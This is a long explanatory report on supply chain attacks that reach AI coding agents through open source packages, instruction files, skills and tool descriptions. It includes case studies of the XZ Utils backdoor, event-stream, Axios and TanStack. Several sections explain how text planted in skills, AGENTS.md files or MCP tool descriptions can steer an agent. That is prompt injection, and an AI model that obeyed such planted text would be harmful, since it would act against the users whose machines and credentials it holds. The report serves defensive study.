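# Slow trust-building attacks on AI agents through the open source supply chain

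## How open source code and instructions reach an AI agent

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites estimates that 90% of modern applications have open source components. Programmers obtain these components as packages, which are units of reusable code published under a name and version number. They download packages from registries, which are public services such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that other software needs is a dependency of that software. Packages often have dependencies of their own, so installing one may also install many indirect dependencies that nobody requested by name.

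A supply chain attack reaches its victims through software or instructions that they get from someone else. For most of the history of these attacks, programmers installed the software, but AI coding agents now do some of this work. An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and install packages with little supervision. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) dates the practical usefulness of these agents to the autumn of 2025. This report covers content that agents read or run while they work, not model training data.

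### What the agent reads first

Suppose someone who runs a small web shop on an open source template asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices as PDF files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides such a job into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The agent repeats these phases many times, and the output of each command shapes its next step. It can read the project's files and run any command that the user could run in a terminal, including package managers, which download and install packages.

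The settings determine how much of this the user sees. In recent versions of Claude Code, an interactive session starts by default in a mode where an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. A manual mode prompts the user before file edits and shell commands. Vyskočil and colleagues doubt that step-by-step approval lasts long, because most developers would eventually choose to allow everything. So the shop owner may find out which package the agent installed only by reading the finished change, if at all.

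The files that the agent reads at the start probably include an instruction file, a text file that tells AI agents how to work in a project. The most widely shared format is called AGENTS.md. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists typical contents: where the relevant code is, which commands to run, and what must be true before a change is complete. More than 60,000 open source projects use the format, according to the format's official site, AGENTS.md. When two such files conflict, the one closest to the edited file takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user overrides both. If the file lists tests, the agent will try to run them, so a line of text in the template can become a command on the shop owner's computer.

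This is the first point where the shop owner trusts strangers, in this case the template's maintainers. A maintainer has the right to accept changes to a project or publish its releases. Anyone else can propose a change, called a pull request, which a maintainer may accept or refuse. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) describes how contributors can become maintainers. They start with no power to alter the project but gain trust by contributing good work over time, and the project may eventually promote them to maintainer. This can happen even if they are anonymous, so the others on the project may never learn their real names.

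Open source could hardly function without some arrangement of this kind, but it puts trust in an unusual place. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), the report of a government meeting on software supply chains, notes participants' observation that buyers of proprietary software have to trust the vendor, while users of open source have to trust the source code and the process that delivered it. In both cases, participants wanted to know who had taken part in the work.

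### How a package arrives

The agent now needs code that produces PDF files. It may recall a suitable package from training, find one in the project's documentation, or search the web. If it uses the documentation or a web page, it is also trusting whoever wrote it. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary AI travel agent that searches for hotels, reads on a blog that an outside service offers a discount, and downloads a Python library the blog suggests. Nobody had vetted the blog or the library before the task began. The model may also invent a package name, which an attacker can then register.

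Yang and colleagues contrast this with conventional software, where developers declare and check dependencies before they deploy a program. The contrast is slightly overstated for coding agents, because a package that the agent adds to the web shop normally ends up in the project's list of dependencies, where a reviewer can see it. But the review comes after installation, when the package's code may already have run.

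After choosing a package, the agent tells the package manager to fetch it. Most projects specify a range of versions for a dependency rather than one exact version, for example any release from 2.3 up to but not including 3.0, and the package manager usually takes the newest release that fits. It then does the same for the package's own dependencies, and theirs. Ladisa and colleagues say the total is usually dozens or hundreds of packages, too many for one user to review carefully. Each package has its own maintainers, and the shop owner now depends on all of them.

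A lockfile records the exact versions that the package manager chose, including those of indirect dependencies, so that the next installation uses the same ones. When Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 specialists to rate 33 safeguards, fixing versions in this way had one of the best ratios of usefulness to cost. A lockfile helps less with a package that is new to the project, because it has no entry for that package yet, and every deliberate update lets in newer code.

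The shop owner also depends on the release system and the registry. The release system, which is the accounts and machines that turn source code into a finished package, has to build the package from the public source. The registry has to deliver what the maintainer published. Przymus and Durieux note that the tools used to prepare a release package normally make it somewhat different from the public source, so a difference alone doesn't prove tampering. Ladisa and colleagues write that malicious code is typically harder to find in a pre-built package than in source code.

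### When the code runs

A downloaded file does no harm until something runs it. Many packages contain install scripts, commands that the package manager runs automatically during installation. npm's documentation lists three main ones, which run before, during and after installation. Some packages need them, for instance to compile a component for the user's machine. Attackers favour them because they act quickly. According to GitHub, which owns npm, a malicious install script can steal passwords and access keys at once, without waiting for anyone to use the package.

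Until July 2026, npm ran install scripts by default for every dependency, including indirect ones. GitHub described these scripts as the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has explicitly allowed them. By default, it also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or web address rather than from the registry. Robert notes in a blog post on the change that a project's own scripts still run, and that pnpm, a rival package manager, had blocked dependency scripts since January 2025.

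The change closes a convenient route but leaves others open. Older versions of npm keep the old behaviour. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), the list of approved scripts is stored in an ordinary project file, which a coding agent can edit, so the protection is strongest where a person reviews that list. More importantly, a package's code also runs whenever a program loads it. In the web shop this happens within minutes, because the agent tests the new invoice feature before reporting back.

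Code that runs at this point usually has the user's rights. Vyskočil and colleagues stress that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its owner, including to secrets and login credentials. A package the agent installs there generally has the same access, unless the user has confined the agent to an isolated environment.

### Skills, tool connectors and prompt injection

Agents can also gain abilities from skills, which are shareable bundles of instructions and scripts for tasks such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that skills load in stages. The agent sees only the name and description of each installed skill at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens further files if needed. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any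 others thoroughly.

The advice is hard to follow at the present scale. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills that ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, held in March 2026. The skills came from 17,130 authors, and 44.3% contained executable code. Skill authors publish there without the lockfiles and automatic checks that help keep known flaws out of older registries. The software around the model runs a skill's commands with the user's permissions. It does not run a skill's setup script automatically, but the model reads the skill's instructions every time it uses the skill, and these may include install commands.

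Li and colleagues found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky install commands in written instructions as in setup scripts, which suggests that a scanner that inspects only setup scripts would miss most of these commands. Their study covers careless authors rather than malicious ones, so it doesn't estimate how common attacks are.

An open source project can include its own skills, so some skills reach an agent without anyone choosing to install them. Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, guidance for companies that build agents, warns that a newly copied project could silently give the agent instructions this way. It recommends loading such skills only after the user has marked the project's folder as trusted.

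Tool connectors are another channel. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside tools and data. According to *SkillGate* (2026), the agent contains an MCP client, and each provider, such as a documentation service or a database, runs an MCP server. The server advertises its tools with descriptions in ordinary language. The model treats these descriptions as trusted context (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, *Securing the AI Agent*, 2026), so whoever writes one can steer the agent.

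Approval offers limited protection. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the operator of an approved server can often change what the server does, or what data it reaches, without asking the user again. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a new tool description can also alter an agent's behaviour, even when no code or package version has changed. A lockfile would therefore not record the new description.

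All these channels feed into the context window, the running text from which the model works, which holds the user's request together with file contents, command output, instruction files and loaded skills. This mixture makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. The attack is easier through a skill or instruction file than through a web page, because the agent reads skills and instruction files in order to follow them, but would have to mistake the web page's text for a command.

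### What makes an attack slow

A slow trust-building attack is a supply chain attack in which the attacker first earns trust through useful or harmless conduct, such as contributing fixes that work or publishing a package that does what its description promises. The attacker later uses that trust to deliver harmful code or instructions. At XZ Utils, a compression library found in many Linux systems, the attacker took part in the project for more than two years before the backdoor was discovered. The preparation time runs from an attacker's first known trust-building act to the first malicious release. The live window runs from that release to its public exposure or removal.

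The delay matters because people tend to check software when they adopt it. A developer who finds one version clean has learned little about the next. Vyskočil and colleagues describe a dependency that was trustworthy until a minor upgrade as particularly devious. *Five Primitives* describes the same weakness in agents generally, where someone decides once to grant trust and every later request relies on that decision.

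*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes another kind of delay, in which an attacker can install a payload weeks before it executes, for instance in an agent's long-term memory. The harmful material is already present during that wait, so a good enough scanner might find it, whereas a slow trust-building attacker may not have written anything harmful yet.

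Account compromise, the use of a genuine maintainer's account or release system without consent, gives an attacker similar powers. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for measuring contributors' reputations, distinguishes impersonation through someone else's account from "reputation spoofing", where someone cultivates a false appearance of expertise to gain rights in a project. If the existing maintainer agrees to hand over the rights, the result is a maintainer takeover. Stronger logins help prevent account theft, but they don't stop someone the project willingly gave access to.

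Instead of exploiting a relationship, an attacker can publish a package whose name resembles a known one and hope that somebody picks it by mistake. *AgentGuard* (2026) groups such names by whether they imitate the original's spelling, structure or meaning; colour-string, for example, imitates the spelling of color-string. Ladisa and colleagues say this method takes relatively few resources because the attacker doesn't have to touch the genuine project.

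Slow attacks can fall under more than one branch of their classification, which covers 107 ways of getting malicious code into open source packages. It includes attackers who create a new package to spread malicious code, either from the start or later, and attackers who persuade an existing project to let them join. Either route can involve months of good behaviour, so "slow" describes how an attacker uses time and trust, whatever the technical method.

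Outsiders cannot always tell which kind of attack has occurred. *DevPhish* (2024), a survey of how attackers deceive developers, mentions the tool SSH Decorator. It remains unclear whether its developer attacked the users or someone else took over the account. Attackers also combine methods. GitHub's account of recent attacks on npm describes attackers exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, often starting with a deceptive message to one maintainer and then using stolen credentials to get into other projects.

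## How strangers became trusted maintainers

The best-documented maintainer takeover happened at XZ Utils, a compression library that Lasse Collin had maintained for years, mostly alone and without pay. An attacker using the name Jia Tan joined as a helper, became co-maintainer and eventually published a version containing a backdoor. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the events from public emails and code records, and the dates below come from it unless otherwise noted.

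The backdoor affected Linux systems where sshd, the service that handles remote logins, indirectly loads XZ's code. On those systems, anyone with the attacker's private key could run any command without logging in.

### XZ Utils: from first patch to co-maintainer

Jia Tan's first patch, or proposed code change, reached the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a small settings file for text editors. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with building the software, and more followed that look harmless even now. Collin first accepted one of these patches into the code on 7 February 2022. He could see only a newcomer sending small, useful patches, which is how most future maintainers begin.

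Later analyses add only a little to what was known about this stage. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, dates Jia Tan's GitHub account to January 2021, nine months before the first patch. Jia Tan went on to write more than 500 patches for several projects. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) singles out one from November 2021 that replaced a function in another library, libarchive, with a less secure one. The libarchive developers accepted it without suspicion, and Lins and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was related to the attack on XZ.

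The pressure began on 22 April 2022, when someone calling themselves Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for his slowness and wrote that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future because his resources were too limited. Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. On 21 June, Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. By 29 June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

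At the time, Collin was reading messages from two rude but plausible users, Kumar and Ens, who were right that the project moved slowly. They now look like sock puppets, false identities used to support or pressure someone while appearing independent. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who found that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. Securelist adds that Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan made similar spelling and grammar mistakes. This evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong.

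Cox concludes that the pressure worked. It probably helped, but Collin had already mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages, and the two had been working together privately. The messages may have sped up a decision that Collin would have made anyway because of Jia Tan's help.

The attacker's powers then grew in stages. Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation on 28 October 2022, which did not in itself give them special access. They had commit access, the right to change the code directly, by 30 December, when they added a batch of changes themselves. They published their first release, version 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023, although Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022. That March, Jia Tan also became the contact for bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open source software. Collin approved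 this change, according to Lins and colleagues. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the XZ website to a service where they controlled the page.

Each of these steps relieved Collin of a chore. It is only in hindsight that they look like the gradual transfer of a project's code, bug reports and public face to one stranger.

In June 2023, someone using the name Hans Jansen sent two patches that made a calculation faster, and Collin and Jia Tan merged them. The backdoor later depended on this change, and Jansen returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version. But the optimisation was reasonable in itself, and Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether it was part of the plan.

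### The malicious release and its discovery

Jia Tan added the hidden backdoor to the project on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. The release came 848 days after the first patch, so the preparation took nearly two years and four months. To Collin, it could have looked like a routine release by a colleague who had been making releases for about a year.

To reach its targets, the new version also had to get into Linux distributions, the ready-made systems that bundle XZ with thousands of other programs. Debian, one of the largest, added it to its development version on 26 February. Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora developer the following day. A corrected but still malicious version, 5.6.1, came out on 9 March, and on 25 March Jansen asked Debian to adopt it. Other unknown accounts supported the request. According to Securelist, when a Debian contributor objected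 to making such a large change this way, one of these accounts urged people to stop debating policy and apply the fix. Debian updated to 5.6.1 on 27 March.

The backdoor came to light a day later because Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring whether a colleague's patch made the database slightly slower. His results varied too much, so he checked what else the machine was doing. He explained in a comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though it was only rejecting logins with wrong usernames. A profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, pointed to XZ's library, which had no good reason to be involved in a login. Freund then remembered a strange memory error in his automated tests a few weeks earlier, after he had updated some packages.

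With the backdoor, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, according to Freund's public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). But Freund wrote in his comment that he hadn't noticed the delay while logging in, and that finding the backdoor had "required a lot of coincidences". Popular accounts simplify this a little. For example, the introduction to *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026), a book on the case, describes an engineer who noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should.

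Freund's discovery was partly luck. He told Leventhal and Cantrill (2024), the hosts of the podcast *Oxide and Friends*, that he stopped and restarted his investigation a couple of times and might not have pursued it without the earlier memory error. He also happened to need a quiet machine while strangers on the internet were trying to log in to it. But he could interpret what he saw because he had worked on PostgreSQL for about 15 years, much of that time on performance.

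The backdoor's faults also gave other people a chance to find it. Testers of Red Hat's distributions had been seeing memory errors in XZ since 4 March, and Jia Tan had misled them with a supposed fix. Someone else might eventually have found the cause, but perhaps only after the backdoor had spread much further. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* puts the discovery just weeks before Debian and Red Hat Linux would have incorporated the code.

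The attacker may also have been in a hurry. sshd loaded XZ through systemd, and on 29 February a developer proposed a change to systemd that would apparently have defeated the attack. Cox mentions security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that the attacker knew the change was coming and sped up. This would help explain the faults, but it remains speculation.

The backdoor was live for 34 days, from 24 February to Freund's warning on 29 March. According to Freund, distributions had adopted the bad versions mostly in pre-release systems, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. The burden fell mainly on volunteers. Debian stopped building packages while it rebuilt its machines. GitHub suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's and restored it on 2 April. Collin then had to review almost three years of changes. He released clean versions on 29 May, according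 to his own page on the incident (2024), published under the name Larhzu.

### Why the takeover worked

Many systems depended on XZ Utils, but its community was small. Przymus and Durieux count about ten active members in its chat channel and say the project had stagnated before Jia Tan arrived. Participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an industry meeting on software supply chains, said the attacker gained trust so easily because the project relied on one main maintainer. Some said their companies assume any commit, or recorded code change, could be malicious. A project with one tired volunteer doesn't have enough reviewers to follow that policy.

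Jia Tan's help was also real. Przymus and Durieux found that most of it went into documentation and translation rather than program code, and that the attacker reviewed even fairly complicated changes reasonably well. Only eight commits were malicious. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), a study of how contribution records might reveal such personas, notes that most of Jia Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the source code. So even a careful reviewer of the first two years would have found little to object to. Collin badly needed help, and a maintainer who treats every eager helper as a suspect will lose the honest ones.

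Lins and colleagues compare this to a system in which whoever invests the most gains the most influence, and a determined group can invest more than a single volunteer. Debian, unlike most projects, has its package maintainers meet in person and check each other's identity documents. Lins and colleagues suggest a similar identity check for anyone about to become a maintainer, but acknowledge that attackers can steal an identity or bribe its owner, and that some honest developers need to stay anonymous for their own safety.

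The apparent outside demand mattered because it made Collin's private difficulty look like a failure towards the public. Creating it took the attacker only a few free email accounts and about eight short messages, compared with two years of actual work. The person those messages promoted was already helping, so the solution seemed obvious.

### event-stream: the first person who offered

Six years earlier, an attacker had taken over a popular package with far less effort. In 2018, the JavaScript package event-stream, which processes data piece by piece, had about two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had published more than 400 packages on npm and had stopped using this one years before. In Changelog Interviews' *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, he recalled that someone emailed him, said the package had been useful to them, and offered to spend a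 few hours a week maintaining it. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr gladly accepted around the start of September. He gave the stranger, who used the name right9ctrl, the right to publish new versions.

On 9 September the new maintainer released a version that depended on another package, flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that the malicious code in flatmap-stream targeted the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, and did nothing on most computers. It was meant to make the Copay app steal account data and private keys from customers with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Tarr said in the interview that the attack had failed completely, but npm reports that Copay first denied releasing any affected version and later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code. npm mentions no confirmed thefts.

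The discovery began in October, when a developer looked into an odd warning message from a different programming tool. On 20 November a GitHub user called FallingSnow asked publicly why right9ctrl had access to event-stream. npm removed the malicious package and the affected version on 26 November, so the malicious code was live for at most eleven weeks. Tarr could no longer intervene. A few weeks after the handover he had given up about 340 old packages at once, and he had also removed himself from event-stream because right9ctrl seemed to be maintaining it properly.

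Many programmers blamed Tarr for giving a popular package to a stranger. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), he answered that he had shared publishing rights before, and that this had been "a widespread community practice" since npm's early days. He wrote that he got nothing from maintaining the package, and that businesses that depend on such code should either pay the maintainers or help maintain it. His defence seems fair as far as it goes, because what he saw was an offer of help, and maintainers at the time customarily accepted such offers.

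Accounts differ on how much trust-building came first. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* says right9ctrl made a series of meaningful contributions before receiving ownership, whereas Tarr remembers an email. Snyk's *A post mortem of the malicious event stream backdoor* describes another kind of preparation. On 5 August, someone using the name Antonio Macias published a harmless version of flatmap-stream and then proposed that event-stream use it. right9ctrl offered to do the work. If the two were the same person or partners, they prepared for about five weeks before they benefited from the handover.

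### The approach to the OpenJS Foundation

Two weeks after Freund's warning, two organisations that support open source projects reported a similar attempt elsewhere. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) describes a series of similar emails, sent under different names, to a council of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The senders wanted the foundation to update one of its popular projects to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities. They also wanted to become maintainers of the project, although they had done little for it.

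The foundation gave them no access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern at two other JavaScript projects outside the foundation and reported their concerns to OpenJS leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency. The alert also listed warning signs for maintainers, which a later section examines.

Ginn and Arasaratnam saw a strong resemblance to Jia Tan. Jacob Bachmeyer (2024) disagreed on the oss-security mailing list, where Freund had published his warning. Bachmeyer pointed out that Jia Tan had contributed patches for some time before seeking a larger role, while these people asked for access up front. He suspected they were ordinary criminals who had heard about XZ and lacked the patience to copy it properly. His explanation is plausible only if the emails arrived after the XZ news broke, and the alert does not date them. The alert also does not prove that the senders meant harm,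 since they never got the chance to do any.

### What the cases have in common

| | XZ Utils | event-stream | OpenJS project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done before gaining or seeking access | Months of patches and reviews | Disputed; perhaps only an email | Little |
| Apparent outside demand | Complaints from several identities | A suggested new feature | Similar emails under different names |
| Who decided | One overstretched maintainer | One maintainer who had lost interest | A foundation with security policies |
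| Preparation time | 848 days | About five weeks, if the August package was part of the plan | Unknown |
| Live window | 34 days | At most eleven weeks | None |
| Intended victims | Linux servers | Customers of one Bitcoin wallet | Unknown |

In all three cases the strangers asked for access instead of stealing it, and presented this as a way to help a neglected or endangered project. The outcome seems to have depended more on who received the request than on how long the stranger had prepared. Tarr gave access quickly because he no longer needed the package and was relieved to find someone who did. Collin took more than a year to give access and kept working alongside the attacker, who therefore had to keep posing as a genuine colleague. The OpenJS request went to an organisation that could refuse without leaving anyone to maintain the project alone.

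That last comparison may mislead, because the OpenJS senders were also much clumsier. Nobody knows whether the foundation would have refused someone with two years of good patches.

### What remains unknown

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Fortune (2024) called the attack probably state-sponsored, which is consistent with the patience and skill involved, but these don't prove it. Amateur investigators studied the time zones recorded with the commits. A moderator of an Openwall (2024) mailing list replied that anyone can fake a time zone, and Collin's review notes on the Tukaani website give ordinary reasons the recorded zones might vary. As of July 2026, Mastronardi said the operator was still unidentified and might never be identified.

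Jia Tan may not have planned the attack from the start. Securelist offers three possible explanations: a small team ran the whole operation, one person managed all the identities, or Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens complained by coincidence. In the third case, the first two years were not preparation. The untraceable email addresses make the coincidence hard to believe, but Securelist acknowledges that its evidence is shaky. Freund also considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but he thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

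The public record may also lack the exchanges that mattered most, since Collin mentioned several times that Jia Tan was helping him privately, outside the public list. He has said he is writing an article about how the backdoor got into the releases, but has given no date.

The frequency of such takeovers is much harder to establish, because outsiders learn only of those that someone exposes. An attacker who gains access and waits looks like any other maintainer. On 1 January 2024 the XZ operation was 26 months old, and no list of known attacks would have included it. Failed attempts can also go unreported. Tarr believes that if he had kept his access to event-stream, he would have removed the bad version when FallingSnow raised the issue, and the story would probably never have made the news. The public knows about the OpenJS emails because the foundation published an alert, but a lone maintainer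 who deletes a suspicious offer has little reason to announce it.

A list of ten exposed takeovers would imply about 12 attacks in total if eight in ten come to light, but 500 if one in fifty does. The known cases don't show which figure is closer. They are probably unrepresentative too, since they include attacks in which the code misbehaved or the target happened to have observant users. Reports may also have increased after XZ simply because people started looking.

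Nobody has counted the harmless handovers either. Volunteers regularly pass projects to people they have never met, and Tarr had shared his publishing rights with others before event-stream. Without a count, a maintainer who is offered help cannot estimate the odds that the offer comes from an attacker.

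## Deceived maintainers and hijacked releases

Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for more than two years before releasing the backdoor. Other attackers have reached far more users in two weeks, or even a day, by relying on trust that belonged to someone else. Attackers earn trust when their own conduct persuades people to give them rights. They borrow it by acting under the name of a person, company or system that others already rely on. They steal it by taking the password or access key that proves someone's identity, which they can use until somebody cancels it. Attacks often combine these methods, as two on JavaScript projects did in spring 2026.

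### Axios: two weeks of work on one maintainer

Axios is a library that programs use to exchange data with web services. On 31 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions through the account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, who explained how they did it in a post-mortem. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces much of the post-mortem on the mailing list where Freund had announced the XZ backdoor.

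About two weeks before the release, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited him to a private Slack workspace, which had channels with LinkedIn posts and profiles of the company's team and other open source maintainers. He now presumes the profiles were fake. The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He assumed it was related to Teams and installed the missing item. This gave the attackers remote control of his computer and, through it, his npm login.

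Saayman wrote that everything "looked legit and was done in a professional manner". The last step also exploited the ordinary habit of rushing through installation prompts. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering*, Willison (2026) admits that he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" to everything to avoid being late.

The Hacker News names six more maintainers of widely used JavaScript projects who reported similar approaches, none of them successful. Pelle Wessman, who helps maintain the testing tool mocha, accepted an invitation to record a podcast but refused to install an app offered by a fake recording site. The attackers then asked him to run a command. When he refused that too, they erased the conversation and disappeared. The security company Socket considers these approaches part of one coordinated campaign.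 If so, the campaign succeeded even though most of its known targets resisted.

The rest of the attack was quick. Early on 30 March, the attackers published a harmless package with a name similar to a known package's. Microsoft (2026) explains that this clean release gave the package a publishing history and made it look less suspicious. About 18 hours later, at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, they published a version of Axios that depended on a new, malicious release of that package. They did the same for an older line of Axios within 39 minutes, according to a researcher quoted on the Openwall mailing list. They left Axios's own code unchanged. The malicious package ran its code during installation, which npm still allowed by default at the time.

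Outsiders noticed the problem at around 01:00 and reported it on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another maintainer contacted npm but could not shut the attackers out because, as Datadog Security Labs explains, the hijacked account had higher permissions. npm removed both versions at 03:15, two hours and 54 minutes after the first one appeared.

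### How widely Axios is used

Published figures for Axios's weekly downloads range from over 3 million, in Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), to over 300 million, in Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*. Microsoft gives over 70 million, and The Hacker News gives nearly 100 million. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues at Google (2026) give over 100 million for the newer line of Axios and 83 million for the older one in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, but they don't explain how they separated the two.

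About 100 million a week is the most reasonable figure. The lowest number is probably a mistake, and the highest could be a monthly total.

SentinelOne's *Securing the Supply Chain* estimates that the malicious versions of Axios were downloaded 600,000 times while they were available. At 100 million downloads a week, Axios would have had about 1.7 million in that time, so the estimate implies that about one in three was malicious. That is possible, but SentinelOne sells protection against such attacks, and the number is best treated as rough. Even a correct figure would be a poor guide to the number of victims, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly and projects with a lockfile usually keep the version they already have. SentinelOne's observation that the first infection came 89 seconds after publication is more informative, because it suggests that automated systems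 were fetching the new version before anyone could have examined it. A coding agent that added Axios to a new project that night would normally have received the malicious version too, since it was the newest.

### Who attacked Axios

On the day of the attack, Larsen and colleagues attributed it to UNC1069, Google's label for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. The malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before, and some of the servers overlapped with those from its earlier operations. Microsoft blamed Sapphire Sleet, which it describes as a North Korean state actor. That group overlaps with UNC1069.

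This attribution is fairly strong for its kind, because two companies with their own data reached compatible conclusions, but it falls short of proof. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, spoke of a "suspected North Korean threat actor" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon later linked the whole surge in open source attacks to a North Korean group. That seems too broad, since researchers attribute many of the year's largest attacks, including the one on TanStack, to other attackers.

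### TanStack: an outsider's code in a trusted build

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. The project's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote a post-mortem the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces in full.

The attacker compromised TanStack's npm releases without tricking a maintainer or stealing a password, as Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) points out. The attacker opened a pull request and closed it within an hour. No maintainer accepted it, but code from it still reached the build system that produces TanStack's official releases. When that system next prepared a release, about eight hours later, the code used the system's permission to publish.

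The Axios attackers exploited the trust that npm and the project's users placed in one person's account, while the TanStack attacker used the identity of a release system. npm lets projects give such a system the right to publish directly, so that maintainers don't have to store access keys that someone could steal. Microsoft recommended this arrangement, called trusted publishing, after the Axios attack, and Saayman planned to adopt it. It is still a sensible measure against stolen keys, but TanStack already used it, and it gave no protection once an outsider's code was running inside the trusted system.

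The malicious versions also had valid provenance attestations, according to the software company HeroDevs' *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source repository and build system produced a release. These records correctly identified TanStack's build system but could not show that everything it ran was harmless. The malicious Axios versions, by contrast, lacked the project's usual link to a trusted publisher, because the attackers had Saayman's login but not the release system's identity.

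This attack involved little slow trust-building. The attacker copied the project only about 26 hours before the first malicious release and didn't need anyone's confidence. The attacker made one small attempt to look familiar by recording the malicious change under a false name that imitated Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Projects now receive so many changes from coding agents that such a name may attract little attention.

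An outside researcher published a detailed warning at about 19:50, half an hour after the first releases. TanStack had no alarm of its own. According to the post-mortem, there was also some luck, because the attacker's code made the project's tests fail, which drew attention to it. Removal was slower than detection because npm does not let maintainers delete a package that others depend on. The team could only mark most of the bad versions as unsafe and wait for npm to withdraw them, which added hours.

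### The worm campaign

The TanStack packages contained a worm, a program that spreads by itself. On each computer where someone installed one of them, the worm looked for access keys. If the victim maintained other packages, the worm used the stolen keys to publish malicious versions of those too, which let it reach users who trusted that maintainer.

The campaign compromised more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, counts at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions, and warns that the totals depend on who is counting. The compromised packages include some from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

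Both articles attribute the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group that extorts money from its victims. NewMaxx relies on analyses by several security companies, while TanStack's post-mortem lists the attacker's accounts but doesn't name a group. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) dates the group's rise to late 2025. It quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes a cycle in which the group plants malware in a programming tool, steals keys from the programmers who install it, and uses those keys to plant malware in the tools those programmers make.

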